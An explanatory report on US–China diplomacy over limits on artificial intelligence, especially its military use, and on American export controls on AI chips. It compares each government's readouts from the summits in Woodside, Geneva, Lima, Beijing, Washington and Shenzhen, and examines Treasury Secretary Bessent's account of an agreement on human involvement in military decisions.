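# US–China talks on limits to AI use, and the role of chip supply

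## What are the two governments discussing, and who speaks for them?

The United States and China have talked on and off since 2023 about limits on artificial intelligence (AI), mainly on its use in war. Over the same period, Washington has restricted sales to China of the chips that run the most capable AI systems. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department filed a rule against Chinese companies renting computing power from advanced chips in other countries, and the rule took effect on 19 November, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). President Donald Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on the day it took effect, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions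 that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

Bessent saw no tension between limits on AI use and chip restrictions. He told CNBC that the understanding on military decisions had "nothing to do with competition". He is partly right, because the two measures work differently. A limit on use achieves little unless both sides agree to it and keep to it, while the United States can restrict chips without China's consent. But each measure affects the politics of the other, and the same few officials now handle both.

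American documents since September 2026 call AI "super intelligence", or SI. The Korea Times reported in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) that Trump prefers the name because "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake". Researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a system far beyond human ability, but the official term covers all AI, including fairly ordinary software. The White House announced that Xi had agreed to use the new name, but the Chinese list of the same summit's results, which the state news agency Xinhua published as *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), uses only "AI".

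### Four kinds of limit

After Shenzhen, Trump used the word "guardrails", which can mean at least four things. An agreement on one of them implies little about the rest.

The narrowest topic is the decision to use nuclear weapons. In Lima in November 2024, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden, then the US president, affirmed that humans should keep control of that decision. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, which predates the autumn 2026 summits, called this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached.

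Other military uses of AI cover a much wider range, from drones that pick their own targets to software that helps plan campaigns. Governments were slow to discuss them. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) describes an official meeting in Geneva in May 2024 as focused on military applications, but the meeting led to nothing further on that subject. Much of the sustained work took place in unofficial talks. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a dialogue on AI in national security for seven years, according to Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026). Bessent says the presidents themselves have now taken up the subject.

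Officials on both sides have also raised the misuse of AI by criminals, terrorists and other groups outside any government's control. After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, Bessent spoke of a "protocol" of best practices to keep powerful models away from such groups. Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, reported for Reuters that Washington wanted to discuss monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks and had floated the idea that AI companies in both countries "police themselves" and share information. Xi told Trump in September that the two countries should work together against misuse and abuse of AI, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*. This is the easiest place to start, because neither government gains when a criminal gang acquires a first-rate hacking tool. MacCarthy and Schonander, writing from outside the talks, would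 go further and include AI help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons on their short list of topics.

The widest gap between officials and outsiders concerns the building and release of powerful models. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would not oblige either side to hold a model back. The proposals for actual limits come from outsiders. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and other American AI companies have called for "pacing the frontier", meaning some management of how fast the most capable models advance. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would constrain China's development of AI and, to a lesser extent, American capabilities.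 Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, has suggested that the governments define red lines for AI in cyber operations, biosecurity and military escalation.

MacCarthy and Schonander consider both McGuire's and Triolo's ideas premature. They would have technical experts from the two sides meet regularly and compare notes, without trading concessions. The governments' conduct is closer to that view. At a G20 meeting around the start of September, China joined the United States in signing the Carolina Principles, which discourage new rules written specifically for AI. After Shenzhen, Trump did say that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but in the same remarks he ruled out regulation that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*).

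### Why chips come into it

An AI model is stored as a very long list of numbers. To answer a question, a computer combines those numbers with an encoded version of the question, doing billions of multiplications and additions for each word it produces. An ordinary processor does a few of these calculations at a time, while an AI chip has thousands of small arithmetic units that work in parallel, with fast memory close by to supply them with data.

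Training, the process that sets the numbers, takes far more computation. The computer runs the model over an enormous amount of text, measures how badly it predicts what comes next, adjusts all the numbers slightly and repeats the process. Training a large model might plausibly take 10^25 operations. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need 10^10 seconds, or about 317 years. Ten thousand of these chips would need less than twelve days if they could divide the work perfectly. In practice they would take longer, because chips spend a good part of their time waiting for data from one another.

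Running a finished model takes little computing power for each answer, but a popular service has millions of users, and a model that works on a task for hours needs computing power the whole time. A country short of chips can still produce good models, but it will run fewer experiments and serve fewer people. The chips also do not have to be inside the country. A Chinese company can rent a data centre in Malaysia and use the results at home, which is the practice the November rule addresses.

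Washington has influence over this supply because so much of it depends on a few companies. Nvidia, in California, designs the leading AI chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of the advanced ones. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that sells the machines that print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. The United States regulates Nvidia directly. Its rules also affect TSMC because they cover many foreign-made chips whose production relies on American tools or software. It influences ASML's exports partly through the American components in its machines and partly through the Dutch government, which licenses those exports. This influence is not permanent, because China is building its own chip industry. Bessent said that effort explains weak Chinese orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip that China may buy under licence. He guessed that Chinese chips are "many years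 behind", but he is an official with an interest in saying so.

An export control requires a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods or technology to certain countries or users. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls on AI chips.

### Who speaks for each side

The presidents are their governments' most influential representatives. They met in Busan in October 2025 and in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen in 2026, and they are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. In Washington Xi said that AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity, as CNA noted in *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*.

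The talks run mainly through the trade channel. Bessent is the lead American official on relations with China, according to a Bloomberg report in Mint. His counterpart is Vice Premier He Lifeng, who oversees finance and domestic commerce and negotiates with Washington on tariffs. In September, China's commerce ministry said the first AI dialogue had taken place "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Before the dialogue, Chen reported that China might instead send Ding Xuexiang, who ranks above He and coordinates policy on technology, AI and semiconductors.

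The foreign ministries play a smaller part than they did. At the 2024 talks in Geneva, the Chinese foreign ministry led its side, and the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side. The Chinese ministry still states the country's principles on AI abroad, and it confirmed in May 2026 that a new dialogue would begin. But according to the Asia Society, it lacks the rank, money and technical staff to direct the agencies that manage AI in China. The Chinese commerce ministry has more leverage because it runs China's own export controls, though more senior bodies can overrule it in sensitive cases.

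On the American side, the Commerce Department should matter a great deal, because it houses both BIS and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main store of expertise in testing advanced models. Yet the bureau's announcement of the November rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Lawyers at WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), read this wording as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue the rule at all. Bessent had publicly criticized the Commerce Department only the week before for failing to blacklist a company suspected of chip smuggling.

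The defence ministries are largely missing from the AI talks. Xinhua's list of the September results has eight numbered items, and the AI dialogue is the seventh. A separate paragraph below the list says the armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", but doesn't mention AI. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, described a similar division of labour, in which diplomats coordinate, the militaries keep up their own regular dialogue, and the trade and finance departments strengthen their contacts. His account appears in *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, a supplement of Chinese origin in the Los Angeles Times.

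Neither Bessent nor He commands any forces, buys weapons or writes the rules for their use. For an understanding on military AI to change anything, Trump would have to turn it into orders to the Department of War (the Pentagon's current name), and Xi would have to do the same through the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces. A Treasury secretary can announce that no "major" operation will start without a human, but military lawyers will want to know what counts as major. Meanwhile, on 30 September, five days after Xi's state visit ended, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the Pentagon's use of AI and drones.

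Putting trade officials in charge also means that the same people handle chips, tariffs and promises about war. That makes it easier to strike a bargain across these subjects, but a quarrel over tariffs could also stall the talks on weapons.

There is still a fair case for having Bessent lead the talks. Trump listens to him, and the 2024 channel between specialists did not survive the change of administration. MacCarthy and Schonander blame that channel's failure on a mismatch, in which American technical experts faced Chinese political and foreign policy officials. The Asia Society's analysis puts more weight on the lack, on both sides, of institutions with technical knowledge and authority over advanced models. If that analysis is right, changing the lead negotiator will not solve the problem. It also warns that Bessent's small staff will be stretched.

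### What counts as an agreement

News reports use "agreed" for almost any summit outcome, so it helps to know what kind of text, if any, records the agreement.

The United States and China have no treaty on military AI. A treaty is a written agreement that binds states under international law. Under the US Constitution, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting, although presidents also make binding agreements in other ways.

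A joint statement is a single text that both governments approve. It usually creates no legal duty, but neither side can later dispute the wording. In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, issued one on a different subject, declaring that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", as A News reported in *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026).

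Each government writes its own summary of a meeting, called a readout, and the two can differ. After the September summit, both governments reported a new dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for warning each other of incidents, so the evidence for both is good. Their accounts of what the leaders agreed on Iran differed. The White House said they agreed that Iran can never have a nuclear weapon, while Xinhua said they agreed that Iran should honour its commitment not to develop one.

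An official's remark is the weakest of these. It commits the speaker's government politically at most, and it cannot commit the other side. Bessent's account of Shenzhen is one such remark. He gave it in a television interview, during which his wording shifted from "any military decisions" to "major military actions". He also left unclear whether the two sides had agreed on any written mechanism, as Fakti.bg observed in *Trump and Xi agree on human control over military AI*.

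Whether a text is a formal agreement does not determine how well governments will behave. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons was not a formal agreement, and that neither side made its restraint conditional on the other's. Each already thought it wise to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons, and the diplomats negotiated only when and where to say so.

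## What did the two governments agree on before 2025?

The nuclear statement came at the end of a year of AI diplomacy that produced little else. Biden and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI when they met in Woodside, near San Francisco, on 15 November 2023. Their officials held one formal meeting on AI over the following year, in Geneva. Biden and Xi made the nuclear statement in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office.

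### Woodside, November 2023

The two governments described the Woodside agreement differently from the start. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), the leaders agreed that the talks should deal with the dangers of advanced AI and help make the technology safer. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023) lists the talks among several areas of "dialogue and cooperation", next to a working group on narcotics, and does not mention AI's risks. According to the ministry's *Wang Yi Gives a Readout on the Common Understandings and Outcomes* (2023), when Foreign Minister Wang Yi later presented the summit's results to the press, he put the AI talks under global governance, together with climate change, rather than under military and security affairs.

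These accounts do not contradict each other, but they would lead an American official to expect a discussion of dangerous systems and a Chinese official to expect one about cooperation. Beijing's main complaint was that Washington was refusing to cooperate. Xi told Biden at Woodside that export controls, investment screening and sanctions "seriously hurt China's legitimate interests". Washington had introduced its broad controls on AI chips 13 months earlier, in October 2022.

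The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a Washington think tank, called the AI result "a modest deliverable" and noted that the leaders had left the form and substance of the talks unclear.

### Geneva, May 2024

Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, and Wang agreed in April 2024 to go ahead with the talks. The two governments then announced agendas that did not quite match. American officials told reporters that the talks would focus on "risk and safety", mainly of advanced systems, and that they were not seeking any particular deliverable, according to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024). They also stressed that US policies were not up for negotiation, Martina and Hunnicutt reported in Reuters' *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*. The Chinese foreign ministry's agenda, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), covered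 technological risks, global governance and "other issues of respective concern". That last phrase let each side raise whatever it liked, and after Woodside, China seemed likely to raise US export controls.

The delegations met on 14 May. Tarun Chhabra, who ran technology policy at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, led the American delegation, which also included Commerce Department officials. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) lists five other Chinese bodies that took part: the science ministry, the industry and information technology ministry, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs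 office.

Each government published its own account the next day. Washington called the discussion "candid and constructive", repeated that AI should be safe, secure and trustworthy, and said it had raised concerns about misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China). Washington did not explain what misuse it meant (Keaten and Chan, 2024, *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China*, Associated Press).

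According to the Chinese account, translated by Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, the two sides agreed on one point, that AI brings risks as well as opportunities. In the same account, Beijing wanted AI to be "beneficial, safe, and fair" and the United Nations to lead in governing it. It also expressed "a stern stance" on American restrictions.

### Did the wrong people meet?

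American analysts usually attribute this thin result to whom each side sent. Scott Singer writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) that the United States brought technical experts for a detailed conversation about the most extreme risks, while China brought foreign policy experts "who were motivated to lift export controls". MacCarthy and Schonander give much the same account. Both pieces come from Washington think tanks, so their account is worth checking against what China said.

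Chinese statements support part of the account. The foreign ministry said that a diplomat responsible for relations with America led the delegation, and that the delegation complained about American restrictions. The legal scholar Karman Lucero writes in Project Syndicate's *Managing the Sino-American AI Race* that China resisted American efforts to separate AI risk from export controls. In his view, the talks were for Beijing about relations with the United States first and AI second. However, the ministry's text records only a protest, not an offer of safety commitments in return for chips.

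The claim about expertise is weaker. Four of the six Chinese bodies present deal with science, industry, economic planning or the internet. One of them, the Cyberspace Administration, had written China's only binding national rules on AI at the time, and Lucero credits the meeting with including agencies that govern the technology. Neither government named anyone below the leaders of the delegations, so an outsider can't tell how many people on either side could have discussed technical questions such as how to test whether a model would help someone make a pathogen. Chhabra and Center were policy officials, not laboratory scientists.

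The Americans also went beyond technical matters. They accused China of misusing AI, which is a political complaint, whatever its merits. Washington had also announced before the talks that its policies were not negotiable, which ruled out discussion of the subject that mattered most to China. According to Lucero, many Chinese specialists thought the American approach was disingenuous, or a ploy to lock China into second place. Catastrophic risks seemed abstract or distant to them, while the export controls were already hurting Chinese companies.

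Ryan Hass, a former US official, spreads the blame more evenly. In Brookings' podcast *From Geneva* (2026), he called the meeting "shambolic" and said poor diplomatic preparation had left the two sides with different expectations of the agenda and outcome. His explanation fits the published agendas better than the account of US experts facing Chinese diplomats, because a Chinese delegation of engineers would still have had instructions to raise chips.

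MacCarthy and Schonander also seem to be mistaken in saying that the meeting focused on military applications. Neither government mentioned any in its account or listed its defence ministry among the participants.

### Why no second round followed

Both governments intended to meet again. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, met Wang near Beijing in late August 2024. According to the Chinese account in Pekingnology's *Readouts of Wang Yi*, they agreed to hold a second round of the AI dialogue "at an appropriate time". The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's meeting* (2024) mentions AI safety and risk but no second round. Sullivan came closer to the Chinese account in the White House's *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan in Press Conference* (2024), where he spoke of "work towards another round".

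Neither government explained in its later statements that year why they never set a date. They still disagreed over the agenda. On his Beijing visit, Sullivan defended the administration's "small yard, high fence" policy, meaning strict controls on a small number of sensitive technologies. He described a "vigorous give-and-take" on the subject that ended without agreement. Time was also short, because the US presidential election was ten weeks away and any promise might lapse when the administration left office in January. But scheduling can't be the whole explanation, since the two presidents still met in Lima.

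The two governments cooperated more easily at the United Nations, where each co-sponsored the other's General Assembly resolution on civilian AI in 2024. The American resolution called for "safe, secure, and trustworthy" systems that would serve sustainable development. China's was about helping developing countries build up their own AI in a "non-discriminatory" environment. Xi had used the same word at Woodside, where he asked for a "nondiscriminatory environment for Chinese businesses" while calling on Biden to lift sanctions. The United States could still safely co-sponsor China's text, because General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations and this one did not oblige it to sell chips to anyone.

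### Lima, November 2024

The two governments published almost the same sentence about nuclear weapons. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". An English version in *Xi meets Biden in Lima* (2024), from China's Ministry of Commerce, uses "stressed" instead of "affirmed" but is identical after that verb. Neither version of the sentence mentions AI, though both appear in a paragraph about AI. A short Xinhua news item, *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), does mention it, referring to human control "instead of AI".

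The two governments' accounts differ in the rest of the paragraph. The White House reported that the leaders had also affirmed the need to address AI's risks and improve its safety, and had stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". Neither China's English text nor Xinhua's Chinese-language original contains any of this, so loose translation does not explain the difference. Both governments have therefore endorsed the sentence on nuclear decisions, but only the US government has said that the leaders reached any understanding on military AI in general.

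Even the sentence on nuclear weapons took about a year to obtain. Sullivan said it was the first time the two countries had made such a statement. A reporter reminded him that China had recently refused to sign a text drawn up in Seoul which, as the reporter described it, ruled out AI in nuclear launches, and asked whether China had changed its position. Sullivan replied, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside", and left the reporter to infer the rest (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024).

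GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* also mentions months of reported Chinese resistance to any talks on nuclear arms. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, saw a further sign of reluctance in the Chinese readout, which puts the nuclear statement in the last sentence of its main body. This is weak evidence, because any readout has to put some item last, but it is consistent with the other evidence.

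### What the sentence covers

A leader's decision to use nuclear weapons comes in the middle of a longer process. Satellites and radars pick up signs of a possible attack, computers sort the signals, and officers judge whether the warning is real. Advisers then present the leader with options, each with its own list of targets. The leader chooses one, and the forces carry out the order.

The Lima sentence covers only the leader's decision to use nuclear weapons. AI could run the early warning and draw up the target lists without either government breaking its commitment. This is a large gap because an intercontinental missile arrives in about half an hour. A leader with a few minutes left to respond has little chance of checking the software's conclusions and may approve them largely on trust.

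The sentence does not cover conventional weapons. Suppose a drone that picks its own targets destroys a radar station that turns out to be part of the other side's nuclear warning system. A human would still decide whether to respond with nuclear weapons, but the crisis would have started with a target the drone chose.

The leaders also did not define "human control". It could mean that a person must approve each launch, or only that a person must have approved, perhaps years earlier, the conditions under which a machine may launch.

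Neither government announced inspections, an exchange of information or any other way to check the promise. Inspectors can count missile silos and satellites can photograph them, but software inside a command centre can't be seen from outside. The governments also announced no date for officials to discuss the promise further.

### Was it worth anything?

Sullivan defended the statement as a first step, telling reporters, "You need to start somewhere". He did not believe that anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI, but he worried that in the longer term two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to reach "a meeting of the minds on basically anything" in either field. He described the statement as nuclear risk reduction, his term for the practices by which states try to avoid mistakes and miscalculation. He distinguished this from arms control, which deals with how many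 weapons a country has and where it puts them.

China had never before joined the United States in a statement about nuclear weapons and AI, and it published this one in Chinese for its own officials to read. It agreed to the statement without any visible US concession on chips. At the same meeting, Xi criticized the export controls, saying that "small yard, high fences" was not what a major country should pursue (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2024), and Biden defended them. The dispute over chips had dominated the Geneva meeting, but it did not prevent the presidents from reaching a narrow agreement six months later.

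The argument against the statement, in line with MacCarthy and Schonander's view of it, is that neither side gave anything up. No one has shown that either government wanted to automate the decision to launch. According to GZERO Media, the Biden administration had already issued its own prohibition in a national security memorandum the month before.

If the promise required no sacrifice, a plausible reason for China's long reluctance is that Beijing, with far fewer warheads than Washington, did not want to be drawn into nuclear talks of any kind and feared that agreeing to one harmless sentence would lead to requests for more. In that case, agreeing to the statement was a diplomatic concession for China but not a military one. That makes it decent evidence that Beijing will discuss the subject, but it does little to show that either country would accept a limit it disliked.

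The agreement's value as a first step depended on what followed. The Lowy Institute noted that the two militaries would have to do significant work to build on the principle. Sullivan was careful not to predict further steps, and when a reporter asked whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry the agreement forward, he said, "No, obviously not." Eighteen months later, when China confirmed that Trump and Xi had agreed to open a new dialogue on AI, little cooperation had followed, according to an AFP report in TAG24, *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

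## What have Trump and Xi agreed on in 2026?

The US and China held no formal talks on AI in 2025. The Trump administration, which took office that January, was "relatively lukewarm" about reviving the dialogue, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Officials instead negotiated over AI chips and a trade war in which some tariffs reached 145% (Africanews, 2026). Trump and Xi agreed on a truce in South Korea that October. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) listed Chinese commitments on fentanyl ingredients, rare earth exports and retaliation against American chip companies. In 2026 the two presidents met three times in just over six months, and AI came up each time.

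### Beijing, 14–15 May

On the flight home from Beijing, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails" on AI. Asked what kind, he said, "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time", according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi*. The two governments have no standard guardrails, and their only earlier understanding on AI was the sentence on nuclear weapons agreed in Lima. Trump sounded less sure in an interview with Fox News, saying that he wanted "some guardrails" but that they were hard to put on "when we are competing with each other".

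Bessent told CNBC that the "two A.I. superpowers" would start talking and set up a protocol to keep "non-state actors" from getting hold of the most powerful models. He seems to have meant a set of good practices that both countries would follow, rather than a legal text attached to a treaty, which "protocol" can also mean in diplomacy.

The Chinese government did not comment on what had been agreed on AI until 19 May, four days after the visit ended. Answering a question at a daily press briefing, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the presidents had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and had agreed on a dialogue between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He spoke in general terms of developing AI and governing it better, and did not mention guardrails, a protocol or non-state actors.

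The White House had published its own list of results, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), two days earlier. After Guo's briefing, Geopolitechs noted that the White House had still not formally announced an AI dialogue. The written evidence from May therefore comes from the Chinese side, and the American evidence comes from interviews. The presidents signed no text on AI, and the two sides' accounts agree only that officials would meet and talk.

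Junmin Wang, a sociologist at the University of Memphis, called the summit "almost unfruitful" on science and technology in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. This is fair in terms of concrete results, but both presidents approved a formal meeting on AI, which their governments had not held for two years.

### How Claude Mythos made the matter urgent

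Days before the trip, American officials told reporters they would explore a new channel for regular discussion of AI. They did so after Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, warned that its new model, Claude Mythos, could pose a global cyber risk, as The Star reported.

The risk came from the model's ability to find software flaws, which are mistakes that let an outsider do something the programmers never intended, such as read private files or take over the machine. Large programs contain many flaws, and finding a serious one in well-tested software has often taken a skilled person weeks or months. A model that works faster helps defenders repair flaws before anyone exploits them, but it also helps attackers break into any computer whose owner has not yet installed the repair. An attacker may need only one flaw that works, while defenders have to deal with all of them and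 then wait for millions of people to update.

The same flaws endanger both countries, because American and Chinese companies rely on much of the same software, including the Linux operating system that runs most of the world's servers. A criminal group with a model as capable as Mythos could attack a bank in Shanghai as easily as one in Chicago.

Bessent told CNBC that Mythos was a "step function jump", meaning a sudden rise in ability, and predicted similar jumps from OpenAI's next release and, within a few months, from Google's Gemini. While only one company has such a model, its government can ask that company to be careful about who uses it, but this gets much harder once several companies in two countries have one.

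Mythos explains Washington's change of attitude better than Beijing's. The Trump administration had shown little interest in AI talks for a year, and its officials linked their new interest to Anthropic's warning. China needed less persuading, since it had announced in August 2024 that a second round of talks would follow the first. Beijing may also have worried that an American company now had a tool that could find weaknesses in Chinese networks, but this is a guess, since Guo mentioned neither Mythos nor hacking.

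Bessent gave no details of the protocol, and it would be difficult to write. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep their strongest models on computers they control, so they can turn away suspicious customers, and their main worry is theft. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, three leading Chinese developers, have released models that anyone can download, and nobody can recall the copies. A rule that kept powerful models away from criminals would therefore require Chinese companies to change more than American ones. The US government also had no binding rule of its own to offer as an example. Bessent said in the same interview that everything American companies had done with the government on safety was voluntary, and that he did not want to "stifle innovation".

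The two sides also distrusted each other's companies. In April the White House had announced measures against "adversarial distillation", in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the answers of a stronger one without permission. American companies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this. A protocol on safe practice would require some cooperation from companies that the US government was accusing of cheating.

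### Washington, 24–25 September

Xi made a state visit to the United States four months later. Bessent had spent much of the preparatory talks the weekend before discussing a channel for AI incidents, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump, however, wrote on social media that AI would be "a big topic of discussion" at the summit but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and that China took the same position, according to an AFP report in the Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

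Trump seems to have meant that he wanted no new restrictions. Xi did not publicly ask for any, but his emphasis was different. At the White House on 24 September, he said both countries had the ability and the responsibility to ensure that AI development "is always under human control". *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), an article for the technology site The Next Web, summarises the Chinese readout of that day's talks. According to the readout, the two sides can continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. This is close to Bessent's concern about non-state actors, but it could cover much more, since American officials had used the word "misuse" in Geneva to criticise China itself.

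The White House published its results in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), shortly before midnight on Friday 25 September. China's list of eight results followed on Saturday. The Korea Times quoted the American sentences on AI in full, and they match the seventh item on Xinhua's list almost phrase for phrase. Both governments announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and said they had agreed to establish a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The resemblance suggests that officials had settled the wording together.

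The remaining differences are small. The White House said the two countries had "established" the dialogue and would hold the next exchange "by November 2026". According to Xinhua's list, they agreed to establish it and would hold the next exchange "in November".

September's result is the best documented of the year, but it is modest. The agreement to exchange views obliges the two governments only to meet and talk. Neither government's passage on AI limits what AI may do or repeats the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons. The incident channel could prove more useful, but Berkowitz noted that the kinds of incident and notification were unclear. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

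### The dispute over a name

The White House also announced that the two leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but Trump himself wrote only that Xi "seemed to like" the new name.

The Chinese foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied that Xi had agreed. It responded that China "attaches importance to the US side's position and respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. It added that all parties could discuss the matter further and "seek consensus", which implies that they had not yet reached one. Chinese documents kept using the term "AI".

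The episode is useful for judging later American claims, though the name itself matters little. The White House said in writing that Xi had agreed to something that Beijing apparently did not intend to do. Beijing did not publicly contradict the claim, presumably because contradicting Trump would have spoiled a successful visit for no gain. So if an American official reports an agreement, the lack of a Chinese denial is weak evidence that China agreed.

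### Shenzhen, 19 November

The third summit took place two weeks after midterm elections in which Trump's Republicans lost control of Congress. Trump came to Shenzhen hoping to strengthen his standing at home, according to analysts in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*. He met Xi first, and Putin then joined them for three-way talks.

According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which follows the Xinhua report, Xi said that the two countries should work together more closely to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". He had said much the same at the White House in September. Xi was describing what the two countries should do, not reporting that they had agreed to do it. The article attributes no statement on AI to Trump,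 although it quotes him as saying that the United States does not support "Taiwan independence".

Trump spoke about AI several times over the two days, and his support for regulation varied. In his remarks at APEC he called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" and "we have to be careful". He also rejected "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA, the broadcaster funded by the US government. He told NBC that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails were good, and told Fox News that they would "work together on reasonable regulations". At the White House the next day he announced "joint guardrails", as Frudd reported, and then added, "But whoever wins SI wins. Remember that."

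Trump did not mention weapons or military decisions in any of these remarks. His view of the race had hardly changed since May, when he told Fox News that competition made guardrails difficult. He had not since explained how the two governments had overcome that difficulty, or what the guardrails were.

### Bessent's statement

The claim about military decisions comes from Bessent's CNBC interview on 20 November, in which he said the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He immediately added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Later he gave a third version, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The Straits Times reported that Bessent counted the agreement among the major achievements of Trump's trip to Asia.

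The three versions differ in scope. The first covers any military decision. The second and third cover only major ones, and the third might cover only the start of an operation. Which version is right matters a great deal to an army, as does what "involved" means in each.

News agencies then changed the wording further. *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide on Major* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reported agreement on "humans making the final military decisions". This is a stronger promise than any Bessent described, because a person can be involved in a decision without making the final one. Bloomberg's version, in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, ruled out autonomous AI only for major actions. Reuters emphasized human involvement in all military decisions that use AI, which would include those where software only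 gives advice. These reports all relied on the same few sentences from one interview, and readers have no official text to check them against.

No such text has appeared. VOA reported the following week that the agreement "was not included in any written statement released after the talks". VOA is a good source on this point because it had no obvious reason to play down an achievement of its own government. The Epoch Times, for which Frudd was writing, asked the White House for further comment on the agreement but had received no reply before publication.

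### Did Xi agree to it?

Bessent's claim is worth taking seriously because he travelled with Trump to Asia, leads Washington's relations with China, and had discussed AI with the Chinese for months. He also made the claim on the record, and making it up entirely would have carried some risk with another summit only weeks away.

An official who wants to show results from a trip can easily make a conversation sound firmer than it was. Xi may have repeated his usual line about human control, Trump may have agreed, and Bessent may then have described the exchange in military terms. This would fit the Chinese account, since "always under human control" covers weapons as well. It fits Bessent's wording less well, because he limited the promise to "major" actions and Xi's phrase has no such limit. Someone added that word, either in the meeting or afterwards, but nothing published so far shows who.

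In Lima, only the American account mentioned military AI in general. In 2026 an American official again reported an understanding on the subject, and the Chinese account again left it out. Beijing has now twice passed up the chance to put its name to a general statement on military AI agreed with Washington, perhaps because it objects to the substance, or perhaps because it dislikes publishing anything that its armed forces would have to interpret.

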